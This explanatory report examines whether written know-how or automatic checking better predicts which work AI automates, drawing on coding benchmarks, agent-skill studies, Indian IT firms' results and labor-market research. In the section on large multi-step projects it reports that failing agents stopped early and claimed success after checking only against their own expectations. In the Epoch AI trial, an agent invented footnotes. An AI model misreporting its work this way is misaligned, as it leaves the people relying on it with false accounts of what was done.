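Documentation in the ordinary sense, meaning instructions for how to do the work, looks less important than one would expect. The Django ticket described a problem and did not have to include a method for solving it. Anthropic reports that its engineers can now give Claude an underspecified problem and leave it to find the method. On its most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, compared with about 26% half a year earlier. (Another Claude model judged success, so the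 exact figure deserves some caution.)

AI has also improved quickly at work that is easy to check but has no written method. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Nobody can write out the steps in advance, but a timer and a set of correctness checks grade the result. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero became better than any human at chess and Go by playing against itself, with only the rules and the result of each game to learn from. It used none of the centuries of writing about either game. Board games are much simpler than office work, but AlphaZero shows that easy checking can sometimes replace written know-how altogether.

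Law and medicine are also extensively documented, in statutes, court rulings, standard contracts, textbooks, journals and treatment guidelines, but their work is harder to check than code. Nobody can run a contract to see whether it works. A badly drafted clause may do no harm until the parties have a dispute years later, and a patient may recover despite the wrong treatment. Usually the quickest check is to ask another expert, which is expensive. Grading a million attempts to train a model would cost $10,000 if running the tests costs one cent per attempt, but $100 million if a lawyer spends half an hour on each at $200 an hour. OpenAI uses trained human reviewers to grade GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, and acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources.

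Licensing, privacy and liability would slow the use of AI in law and medicine even if checking took no effort, so comparing coding with those fields doesn't isolate the effect of checking. Comparing tasks within one field would be fairer. A lawyer can easily check whether a cited case exists, but not whether an argument will persuade a judge. If ease of checking is what matters, AI should take over easily checked tasks sooner than equally well-documented tasks that are hard to check.

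Abundant public code clearly helped, since models learned programming from it. But law and medicine have a great deal of public text too, and examples alone did not get models very far at first. Jimenez and colleagues trained two small models on tickets and fixes from 37 other projects, without using tests as a reward. The better one scored 0.70%, lower than Claude 2. This is weak evidence, because Claude 2 was probably a much larger model. The effects of public code and automatic checking are also hard to separate, because a model learns nothing from reward until it succeeds at least occasionally, as the formula above implies. A model that had never read any code would never fix the Django bug by chance.

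The priorities of AI companies are harder to rule out as an explanation. Their staff write code, so they can judge whether a model is good at it, and a good one helps them build the next model faster. That must have increased the money and attention that coding received. But coding was a priority partly because code is easy to check. Jimenez and colleagues give this as a reason for basing a benchmark on coding. A company that cared just as much about contracts would still have had to pay lawyers to check a model's work. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to find work that is easy to check but of no special interest to AI companies, and see whether AI also took it over early.

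Automatic checking is the best-supported explanation, though it depended on public code. Documentation explains part of the result in a narrower sense, because a test is a written standard for the result. Coding therefore supports a link between codification and automation, but the documentation that mattered described how to recognize a good result. A forecast based on the number of manuals would have ranked law about as high as coding.

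### Outsourced coding in India

India's large IT companies earn much of their money by building, testing and maintaining software for foreign clients. If codification and outsourcing are both early signs of automation, these companies should have been among the first to suffer.

The largest, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), did cut jobs early. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 2% of its workforce, about 12,200 people in middle and senior management (Reuters, 2025). By the time it published its results for the September quarter, its headcount had fallen by 19,755. Republic World's *Tata Consultancy Services Q2 FY 26 Results Out* attributes the cuts to redundant skills and to the company's failure to find new positions for some staff. Managers' work is usually less codified than that of the programmers below them, so these cuts are not a good example of codified work being automated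 first.

Hiring has since recovered a little. Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026) reported that the five largest companies added 16,055 people between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 a year earlier. The increase is at most 1.6% of their combined workforce of more than a million, and the earlier figure was low mainly because of the TCS cuts. New graduates made up 60 to 65% of the increase, even though beginners tend to get the most fully specified tasks.

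Revenue at India's large IT firms has been growing slowly. TCS's revenue was $7.642 billion in the September 2026 quarter, up 2.4% from a year earlier (EconoTimes, *TCS and Infosys Report AI Metrics as ‘Anti-AI’ Thesis Lacks Flow Data*, 2026). Compared with the previous quarter, revenue rose 2.3% at HCLTech, 1.2% at Infosys and 0.5% at TCS, and did not change at Wipro (EconoTimes, *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth*, 2026). Profits have held up better. Operating margins were 24% at TCS and 21% at Infosys, and neither fell during the quarter (Dhruvaraj, *India’s IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures*, 2026).

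Business Today's *AI revenue is surging at Indian IT firms* (2026) examines whether the companies' new AI business is adding to their sales or replacing older services. TCS's figures suggest it is partly replacing them. The company puts its AI revenue at $3.1 billion a year, or about $775 million a quarter, but its total quarterly revenue grew by only about $180 million over the year. Unless AI was already bringing in almost $600 million a quarter a year earlier, TCS's other business shrank. Some of that apparent shift could be relabeling, since a company can decide which projects count as AI.

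Weak demand also has causes other than AI. TCS's revenue, adjusted for exchange rates, was already falling in the last quarter of 2024, according to Outlook Business' *TCS Q2 Remains Flat*. That was before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026) lists economic uncertainty and geopolitics alongside pressure from AI on prices. American visa rules have also pushed Indian IT companies to hire more people in the US.

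The best evidence for codification as an indicator comes from which jobs are disappearing. Neeti Sharma, chief executive of the recruitment company TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard that layoffs exceed replacement hiring in application maintenance, manual testing, infrastructure support and basic technical support. Sharma said AI is reducing the need for routine work in these roles, while hiring in AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity and specialized engineering is growing by about 16% a year. This is one recruiter's account, but it fits well with the theory that AI automates codified work first. It gives less support to outsourcing as an indicator, because foreign clients outsource both manual testing, where jobs are being lost, and cloud engineering, where hiring is growing.

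### What was still hard

Writing more code has not led to a similar increase in finished software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026 and compared those that had adopted AI coding tools with those that had not yet. After companies adopted coding agents, their developers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. But the number of issues the companies resolved did not clearly rise, and the results rule out an increase of more than 12%. Employment did not change significantly either. The main obstacle was review, as colleagues took longer to check each change, commented more and sent a larger share back for revision.

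This bottleneck fits the argument about checking. Automated tests can show that a change fixes the Django bug, but somebody still has to decide whether it belongs in the system and take responsibility if it breaks something later. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change to its code. The company estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot. People or other safeguards would have had to catch the rest.

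Unclear requirements also remained a problem, and benchmarks mostly leave them out. When engineers reviewed SWE-bench tasks for the Verified set, they flagged 38.3% of the tickets as underspecified. An AI system taking the test could not ask the person who wrote the ticket for clarification, as a developer on the project could have. For SWE-Bench Pro, Deng and Da had people add enough context to make every task solvable. A high score is therefore weak evidence that AI can find out what a client wants.

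Large systems are hard for AI to build even when the requirements are clear. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine leading models on 69 projects, each a chain of 5 to 15 substantial requests in which a model had to build on its own earlier code. Every request came with a specification or a similar standard, and two rounds of expert review checked that the tests matched it. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 18.5% of its attempts at whole projects, and 38 of the 69 projects were not completed by any model. The projects average about eight requests. If a model passed each one independently 82% of the time, it would finish all eight in only about 20% of attempts, so a low score on projects is compatible with a fairly good record on single requests. But chance does not explain all the failures, because the failing agents often stopped early and reported success after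 checking their work only against their own expectations.

Anthropic regards deciding what to build as the part of the work furthest from automation. It says its engineers progress from fixing a broken button, to investigating why a network is slow, to choosing what the team should build next quarter. Claude can do much of the first two but is still considerably worse than people at choosing goals. At the boot shop, an agent could repair the refund page in minutes, but the owner would have to decide whether to offer free returns. No ticket would contain the answer, and she might need a year of sales figures to find out whether she was right. Such decisions are both hard to specify and slow to check, so the fact that people still make them does not show which obstacle matters more.

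## Do written instructions make AI better at a task?

The history of coding suggests that automatic tests mattered more than manuals, but it can't show what would have happened without the manuals. Researchers can test the effect of written know-how by giving an AI agent the same task with and without it. These experiments are the closest thing to a causal test of codification, although they show only whether AI can do a task, not whether anyone hands the task over. The results seem contradictory at first, because written procedures raised success rates by about 17 percentage points on one set of specialized tasks but by almost nothing in several studies of ordinary coding.

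### What an agent skill contains

An agent skill is a folder built around a file called SKILL.md, which has a name, a short description and instructions. The folder may also hold scripts and reference documents. The boot shop's file might look like this:

```
name: boot-refunds
description: Use when a customer wants money back for boots.

1. Look up the order. If it is above $200, pass it to
   the manager and stop.
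2. If the photo of the soles is too dark to judge, ask
   for another.
3. Run count_days.py to get the days since delivery.
4. If the boots are unworn, refund in full up to 30 days
   and half after that. Record the decision and stop.
```

An agent with many skills first sees only their names and descriptions, then loads the full instructions for those that seem useful. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as *S* = (*C*, *π*, *T*, *R*), where *C* is the condition for using it, *π* is what to do, *T* is when to stop, and *R* is the interface through which an agent calls it. In the example, the description gives *C*, the numbered steps give *π* and *T*, and the name is part of *R*. A skill differs from a tool such as `count_days.py`, which does one thing and has no rules about when to use it, and from a plan, which has steps but is usually made by an agent for one occasion.

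*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that there were about two million public skills by April 2026, for tasks ranging from software testing to research. The skills' average quality was 6.2 out of 12 on the paper's own scale.

### Specialized tasks

SkillsBench measures how much skills improve AI performance on a task. Its current version has 87 tasks from eight fields, such as finding flood risks in river data or comparing hedge funds' regulatory filings. Each task comes with a program that checks the result, so nobody has to judge it. The skills must apply to a class of tasks and must not contain the answer to the task being tested.

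The benchmark has three conditions: no skill, a human-written skill, and a skill that the model writes for itself. For the first two, Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of a model and a *harness*, the software that lets a model run commands and open files. Each combination tried every task three times per condition, or 9,396 attempts in total. Human-written skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 points. All 18 combinations improved, with gains ranging from 4.1 points for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 points for the Chinese model GLM 5.1.

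The flood task shows how a skill can help. Without one, agents improvised their own statistics and succeeded in 1.9% of attempts. The skill named the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, the standard American method for estimating how often a river floods, and explained which functions to call. With the skill, they succeeded in 68.5% of attempts.

The average gain probably overstates how much a typical skill helps on a typical task. Reviewers accepted only 87 of 400 proposed tasks and rejected those that agents could solve without guidance. They also chose skills from the top quarter for quality. The study did not compare skills with irrelevant text of the same length, so it can't fully separate the value of the procedure from the effect of a longer prompt. However, irrelevant text seems unlikely to have taught agents flood statistics.

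Ordinary published skills help less than the benchmark's own. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reran the 87 tasks with nine combinations of model and harness, and the benchmark's own skills raised success rates by 4.6 to 19.5 points. For 23 of the tasks, they also searched 37,596 published skills and tested the most relevant ones. The figures below are success rates.

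| Model | No skill | Benchmark's skill | Most relevant published skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 36.2% | 49.3% | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.0% | 44.9% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17.4% | 18.8% | 14.5% |

Relevance to the topic was not enough. One task required cleaning up laboratory results recorded in unknown units, and the top-ranked skill converted units only if the user already knew them. Cheng and colleagues therefore scored each skill by how many of the task's steps it supported:

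match = (*F* + 0.5*P* − *C*) / *N*

where *N* is the number of steps in the task, *F* is the number that the skill fully supports, *P* the number it partly supports, and *C* the number on which it contradicts the task. A skill that fully supports two of five steps, partly supports two and contradicts one scores (2 + 1 − 1) / 5 = 0.4. Choosing skills by this score instead of by relevance raised success by 4 to 6 points. That was only three or four more successes in 69 attempts for each model, so it is weak evidence.

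### Skills that make agents worse

Skills lowered the average success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks in SkillsBench, by at most 7.4 percentage points. Li and colleagues compared failed attempts with successful ones and found that the harmful skills usually prescribed a single correct but heavy method and gave no simpler alternative in case it failed.

One of the worst cases was a task to schedule exams. Its skills recommended integer programming, which finds an optimal schedule by solving a large set of equations and constraints. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, DeepSeek's model succeeded in all three attempts without the skills, once by starting with a rough schedule and improving it. With the skills, it ran out of time in all three. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time with the same skills. In one attempt its solver also failed, but the model switched to a simpler method.

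The effect of a skill therefore depends heavily on the model and harness using it. On 32 of the 87 tasks, the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others.

### Coding agents get little from extra instructions

The results for coding are much less favorable. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public coding skills. A model wrote ten requirements for each skill based on what the skill claimed to teach, which should have favored the skills. Four combinations of model and harness then tried all 980 requirements with and without the relevant skill. On average, they passed 76.6% of the checks without it and 76.9% with it.

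Only six of the 98 skills had a statistically significant effect, four of them helpful and two harmful. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about five. Two of the effects still look real because they went in the same direction in all four combinations. A skill that explains a library for reading configuration settings raised the score by 17.7 points, and a skill on running several operations at once lowered it by 17.0 points.

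Context files, which each describe one software project, did not significantly improve coding agents' success in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026). The study tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such a file. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points, which is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.21). Agent-written files lowered it by about 2 points on these tasks and by 0.5 points on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, and neither drop was significant. Agent-written files increased the cost of a task by 20 to 23%, and the developers' files increased it by up to 19%.

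The agents had not ignored the files. When a file mentioned a package manager called `uv`, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code. All this made them slower without making them noticeably more successful. (The tests may have missed some benefits, such as code that follows the project's style.)

A smaller experiment from July 2026 also detected no gain in correctness. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on up to 17 tasks from three projects. The agents worked with no context file, with the whole file in the prompt, or with a set of reference pages they could open. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of attempts without context and 55.6% with either the file or the reference pages. Codex succeeded in 58.8% without context, 56.9% with the file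 and 52.9% with the reference pages.

Finding no effect means little unless the study could have detected one. The last column below gives the largest average gain reasonably compatible with each result. The figures for Han and Gloaguen are rough calculations from their published results, since neither study reports such a limit.

| Study | Size | Change in success | Largest plausible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
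| Han and colleagues | 980 requirements, 3,920 pairs of runs | +0.3 points | About 2 points |
| Gloaguen and colleagues, developers' files | 138 tasks, four agents | +2.4 points | About 6 points |
| Khatri, Claude Code | 15 tasks, three attempts each | +2.3 points | 10 points |
| Khatri, Codex | 17 tasks, three attempts each | −1.9 and −5.9 points | 15 points |

The limits for Khatri's study are less reliable than they look, because most of its tasks were so easy or so hard that an agent always passed or always failed, whatever it had read. Khatri calculates that a study of this size would miss a 30-point effect 43% of the time, and that detecting a 10-point effect reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. The other two studies are better evidence. Their results are consistent with a modest benefit from context files, but not with one near 16.6 points.

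### A procedure the agent lacks

The simplest explanation for these differing results is that instructions help when they supply a procedure the agent would not have used, and do little when they repeat what it already knows or can look up. Coding agents have learned from huge amounts of public code and can search the project they are working on. An agent estimating flood risk has only a table of river levels, which does not include the standard method.

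The best evidence for this comes from a single skill in the study by Han and colleagues, for testing software with the tool Vitest. The agent had to install Vitest before it could run any tests. Without the skill, Codex with the small model GPT-5.4-mini installed it for only four of ten requirements. With the skill, it did so for all ten, and its score rose by 41 points. The other three combinations of agent and model already installed Vitest nine or ten times out of ten, and the skill gave them no consistent benefit.

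Gloaguen and colleagues also had agents write context files, then deleted the rest of the project's documentation. The AI-written files raised the agents' success rate by 2.7 points, though they hadn't helped while the documentation was there. This fits the explanation that the files repeated the documentation, but the gain is small, which suggests that the agents could learn most of what they needed from the code.

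Even an agent that chose the wrong method may not need more documentation. Khatri looked at the attempts that came closest to passing and found that the agents mostly failed at design and execution. In one task, an agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but wrote code that tried again after the token failed. Nothing in the project's context file would have corrected this.

To gain from a written procedure, an agent has to both lack it and be good enough to carry it out. Weaker agents should lack more procedures, but they do not always gain more from instructions. Qwen's model, the weakest that Cheng and colleagues tested, gained less than GPT-5.5 in every harness. In SkillsBench, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the lowest score without skills and also the smallest gain. If this is right, a manual may make little difference while AI is too weak to follow it, make a large difference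 for a while, and then stop mattering once models already know the procedure.

The choice of tasks probably also explains some of the gap, because SkillsBench selected tasks on which skills help. To measure how much, researchers could first record which steps an agent takes unaided, then write one skill that supplies the missing steps and another of the same length that repeats the steps the agent already takes.

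### Missing context inside companies

An agent is likely to lack a company's private procedures. It could not learn from public text that the boot shop sends refunds above $200 to the manager. If the reconciliation is right, missing or scattered documentation should hold back automation more in companies than in open-source software.

Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 offers some support. It examined how businesses used Claude through its API, which connects it to their own software. More complex tasks tended to have longer inputs, and inputs that were 1% longer came with outputs about 0.38% longer. At that rate, doubling the length of the output would take about six times as much input. Anthropic concluded that some companies may have to invest in collecting and organizing their information before they can use AI for complex work.

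This is a correlation, and the length of an answer is a crude measure of what AI has done. Complex tasks might need long inputs even in a company with perfect records. The data also omit the most relevant cases, the tasks that companies never gave to Claude because the necessary information was missing. Forrester's prediction about contact centers without the necessary knowledge is consistent with the correlation, but it is only a forecast. A company could test this directly by organizing the procedures of some randomly chosen departments and comparing how much work those and other departments later handed to AI.

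### Skills that AI writes for itself

If the obstacle is a missing procedure, an AI that could write its own would not have to wait for a person to write one. The first version of SkillsBench, from February 2026, reported an early test of this. On average, models scored 1.3 points lower when they wrote down relevant procedures before starting a task than when they had none, while human-written procedures raised scores by 16.2 points.

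In the current version, one session of the agent writes the skill and a fresh session uses it. Three combinations of model and harness scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with these skills than with none. In ten of twelve attempts that Li and colleagues examined, the second session never opened or mentioned the skill, so it did no harm. Other skills stated mistakes confidently. In a task to calculate the mass of a scanned object, a model wrote in its skill that the measurements were in millimeters, and the answer was wrong by a factor of about a thousand.

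These models wrote their instructions without testing whether they worked. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) added testing in *Skill∞*, in October. Their agent starts with a template that names the task but gives no advice. It studies records of failed attempts, writes one or two revised skills, tests them, and submits them to a separate AI reviewer. It can try up to four revisions for each skill. The agent's instructions for improving skills are themselves a skill, which it had earlier improved by the same method.

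With OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on 83 tasks from SkillsBench, the results were:

| Skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Written by the model without testing | 42.9% |
| Human-written | 56.4% |
| Improved automatically, with the original improvement instructions | 55.9% |
| Improved automatically, with the improved instructions | 60.7% |

Automatically improved skills led human-written ones by 4.3 points, which is a small lead for 83 tasks, and another selection of tasks might reverse it. The lead appeared again when Tao and colleagues changed the model, and when they changed the harness. It varied greatly by field. In mathematics, automatically improved skills scored 92% and human-written ones 40%, but there were only five mathematics tasks. Human-written skills were ahead by 10 to 17 points in cybersecurity, natural science and finance.

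The method depends on automatic scoring to identify which revision worked. It would suit the boot shop's refunds if the shop had kept a few hundred past requests with the correct decisions, but it would be much less useful for deciding whether to offer free returns.

### How AI-written procedures shorten the warning

Documentation is an early sign of automation only if people write it long before a machine can use it. When an AI agent writes the procedure from its own attempts at the task, the document appears only once AI is already learning to do the work.

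Suppose the boot shop has no refund script, only its old emails and a list of payments. One evening the manager has an agent practice on last year's refund requests. By morning it has written a skill that matches her staff's decisions in 95% of cases, and she starts using it that week. The work goes from uncodified to automated in a few days, and the only written procedure is a private file that no forecaster will see.

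Even a forecaster who could see every human-written manual would miss some of these cases, because AI began to do some tasks without better documentation from people. GPT-6 Luna never succeeded on 19 of the 83 tasks, either alone or with the human-written skill, but with automatically improved skills it succeeded in 30.5% of attempts at those tasks. For the boot shop, the earliest visible sign of automation would have been its record of past decisions, which it might have kept for years for its accountant.

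## How well does codification predict automation compared with other signals?

Codification is worth tracking only if it adds information that test scores, usage records and trials of AI do not provide. Studies of whole occupations give some support for using it, because young workers have fared worse since 2022 in jobs that rely on knowledge taught from books. But these studies measure codification crudely, and in the best-known one, codification adds little predictive power beyond the share of people in an occupation who went to college. Other signals better predict when AI will be able to do a task.

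### Which tasks need tacit knowledge?

*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* tries to predict which jobs AI will eventually be able to do, whatever current models can manage. It starts from *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines, and the reverse. Three language models scored about 19,000 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. A task's score is

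score = (*V* + *D* + *T* + *G*) / 4

where each letter is 0, 1 or 2, and a higher number means easier to automate. *V* is how much trained workers differ in performance. Large differences suggest that evolution has not prepared people for the task. *D* is how much digital data on the task exists, *T* is how little tacit knowledge it needs, and *G* is how small an advantage the human brain has.

Entering data from paper forms scores *T* = 2, because a beginner can do it by following clear procedures. If it also scores *V* = 0, *D* = 0 and *G* = 2, its average is 1. Developing a trading strategy scores *V* = 2, because traders' results differ hugely. If it also scores *D* = 1, *T* = 0 and *G* = 2, its average is 1.25. With these scores, developing a trading strategy, which takes years of experience, ranks as easier to automate than data entry, which has clear procedures.

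A similar pattern appears across the whole index. It ranks management, science and engineering as the most exposed, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least. *T* is negatively correlated with the other three scores, and even with the index that includes it. If the index turns out to be right, a forecaster who looked only for work that needs little tacit knowledge would have done badly.

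It is too early to know whether the index predicts automation correctly. The paper compares it with other indices, not with later automation. The index has a correlation of 0.72 with an earlier set of ratings, in which GPT-4 judged which tasks language models could speed up, and a negative correlation with three indices from before ChatGPT, including Osborne and Frey's. The agreement with GPT-4's ratings is weak evidence that either set predicts automation, because language models produced both.

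### What employers pay for schooling and experience

*Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) looks at pay, using years of schooling as a rough measure of codified knowledge and years since leaving school as a rough measure of know-how gained through practice. If AI makes codified knowledge easy to get, an extra year of schooling should raise pay less than it used to.

In their model, a worker's codified knowledge, *E*, and the codified knowledge that AI supplies, *M*, add up to a single input. In the simplest version, the return to schooling is proportional to *E* / (*E* + *M*). If the worker supplies 100 units and AI adds 8, this fraction falls from 1 to about 0.93, so the return to schooling falls by about 7%.

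Using American survey data from 2018 to June 2026, Levy Yeyati and colleagues compared the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI with the quarter least exposed. Before ChatGPT's release, an extra year of schooling was associated with roughly 7.5% more pay in the most exposed occupations. Afterwards, this premium fell by about 0.55 percentage points relative to the change in the least exposed occupations. The result barely changed when they allowed for each occupation's own earlier pattern of pay, and they found no similar break at the start of the pandemic.

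The gain from one more year of experience rose by about 0.26 points for people three years into their careers, stayed the same at fifteen years and fell by 0.12 points at twenty-five. Levy Yeyati and colleagues suggest that some of what older workers know applies to ways of working that AI has made obsolete.

Schooling is a poor proxy for the codification a forecaster would observe. A forecaster can't tell from a lawyer's degree whether her firm has written down how it reviews contracts. The wage premium for schooling could also fall in an occupation where AI helps everyone but hasn't taken over any tasks.

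### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most closely watched evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. In the August 2026 version, with data to June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% since November 2022 in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grown by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed occupations was still growing.

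The gap opened because companies hired fewer young people, while departures did not increase. Codification may explain the drop in hiring. Recent graduates mostly know what textbooks and courses taught them, which AI can supply, whereas older colleagues have also learned from practice.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, rate 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 for how much codified knowledge they require, and separately for tacit knowledge. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations with high codified scores, and older workers' employment grew faster in occupations with high tacit scores. After controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the study found that the tacit result remained statistically significant but the codified result did not. A forecaster who already knew an occupation's share of graduates would therefore have learned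 little from its codified score.

Education also weakens the main result. For firms in the data since 2018, the figures below show how much less young workers' employment grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

| What the comparison holds constant | Gap in percentage points (standard error) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 (3.6) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) |
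| Working from home | −15.2 (4.6) |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 (5.3) |
| All three | −8.0 (5.7) |

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, accept that interest rates affect employment in general, but argue that they poorly explain the especially large fall in entry-level hiring. Rates were an obvious alternative explanation because they began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. The table supports the paper's argument, as does the fact that the gap kept widening after rates had peaked. However, the paper's measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect of rates on office jobs.

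Another objection is that companies have been hiring and dismissing few people of any kind. This hurts people looking for a first job most, and exposed occupations hire many new graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a similar gap appears in jobs that do not require a degree. Still, the hiring cycle explains part of the change. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed ones during the pandemic and have since lost about 30. About 13 points of that loss reversed the earlier gain, which leaves about 17 to explain.

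The size of the effect may also be specific to ADP's clients. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 in the U.S. government's American Community Survey, where it was not statistically significant. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services and differ most for education, health and public administration. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim to have shown that AI caused them.

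### Ratings that may already contain the answer

Raters may call a task codified partly because it looks like something AI could do. For example, the index inspired by Moravec's paradox used language models as raters, and its instructions defined a score of 2 as "most automatable" on every factor, including tacit knowledge. A model judging whether a beginner could do a task was therefore also being asked to predict automation. The ratings may also reflect job titles. One of the three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave high scores to every kind of technician, from pharmacy to forestry.

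Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not mention automation in their instructions to GPT-5.4-mini, but OpenAI presumably trained that model on text written after ChatGPT's release, including articles about the jobs AI was taking. Training on such articles could have led the model to associate programming with the work AI does, and this could have affected its ratings of programming jobs. Reading the news can affect human raters' judgments in the same way.

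The instructions also define codified knowledge as something people learn through formal education. They list law, medicine and programming as codified, and customer service as tacit. But a call center may script every question its agents ask, so a forecaster looking for written procedures would classify much of customer service as codified. The score probably reflects whether a job needs a degree more than whether its procedures are written down, which would explain why it adds so little information beyond the share of graduates.

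Researchers could avoid much of this bias by counting written procedures that predate the forecast period. If they have to use ratings, they could check for bias by adding a sentence saying that AI now does the task to a random half of the task descriptions. If codification scores are higher for those tasks, raters are using what they know about automation.

### Benchmarks and time horizons

A high benchmark score shows directly that AI can do a particular kind of task, at least under test conditions, which the existence of a manual can't show. But scores are high only once AI can already do the task, so a forecast has to come from the trend in scores.

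Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that benchmarks are a poor leading indicator because they have to consist of tidy tasks with clear endings. Its example is GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. Models matched human experts on it soon after its release, yet AI's economic effects remained small. The criticism is fair as a point about how realistic the tasks are, but a delay of a few months does not show that GDPval failed as a leading indicator.

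METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by *time horizon*. A model's 50% time horizon, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In a simplified form,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + *t* / *H*)

where *t* is the time an expert needs and *H* is the model's horizon. With a horizon of 27 hours, a model would have a 90% chance on a 3-hour task, 50% on a 27-hour task and 10% on a 243-hour task.

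*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives a range of time horizons up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about one hour. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months.

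A trend like this lets people forecast capabilities by a given date, which they couldn't do from a procedure manual. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that this prediction already looked too low by March, because a new model had reached about 12 hours. The November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original prediction, although METR had changed the tasks since then.

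The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Human time is also an uneven guide to difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

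The larger weakness of a time horizon is that it doesn't show which tasks of a given length AI can do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on METR's tasks that call for judgment. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

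AI models' time horizons are much shorter on companies' own work than in METR-style estimates. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated METR-style horizons from models' scores on other benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, these estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI had measured on its internal research work and 41 times as long as Google's.

Codification could improve predictions based on how long a task takes a human. To test this, researchers could predict each model's success on METR's tasks from human time alone, then see whether models do better than predicted on tasks with a written procedure. They would also have to separate the effect of a written procedure from that of an automatic check, since many of METR's tasks are checked automatically.

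### Two hours of copying and pasting

Epoch AI recommends a simpler signal, giving AI real work and seeing what happens. In February 2026 one of its researchers tried this with three of the organization's own tasks. The most tedious was publishing a finished article, which takes a person about two hours. They have to move the text from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and to Substack, a newsletter platform. They also have to paste in tables as screenshots, because Substack does not accept tables, and add the footnotes one by one.

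Two AI agents failed to move a document with footnotes into Substack, although anyone could write down the steps for a newcomer and judging the result takes no special skill. A forecaster relying on codification would have expected agents to manage this task early. Anthropic's Claude, working through a browser extension, could not copy the whole document at once and ended up reading it screenshot by screenshot. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas moved the main text successfully but invented the footnotes.

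The researcher gave agents a 10% chance of completing the boring two-hour procedure by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by mid-2028. Another task, rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters, would take a person several days, yet the researcher gave agents a 50% chance of completing it sooner, by around late 2027. The shorter task looked harder for AI, much as Moravec's paradox suggests.

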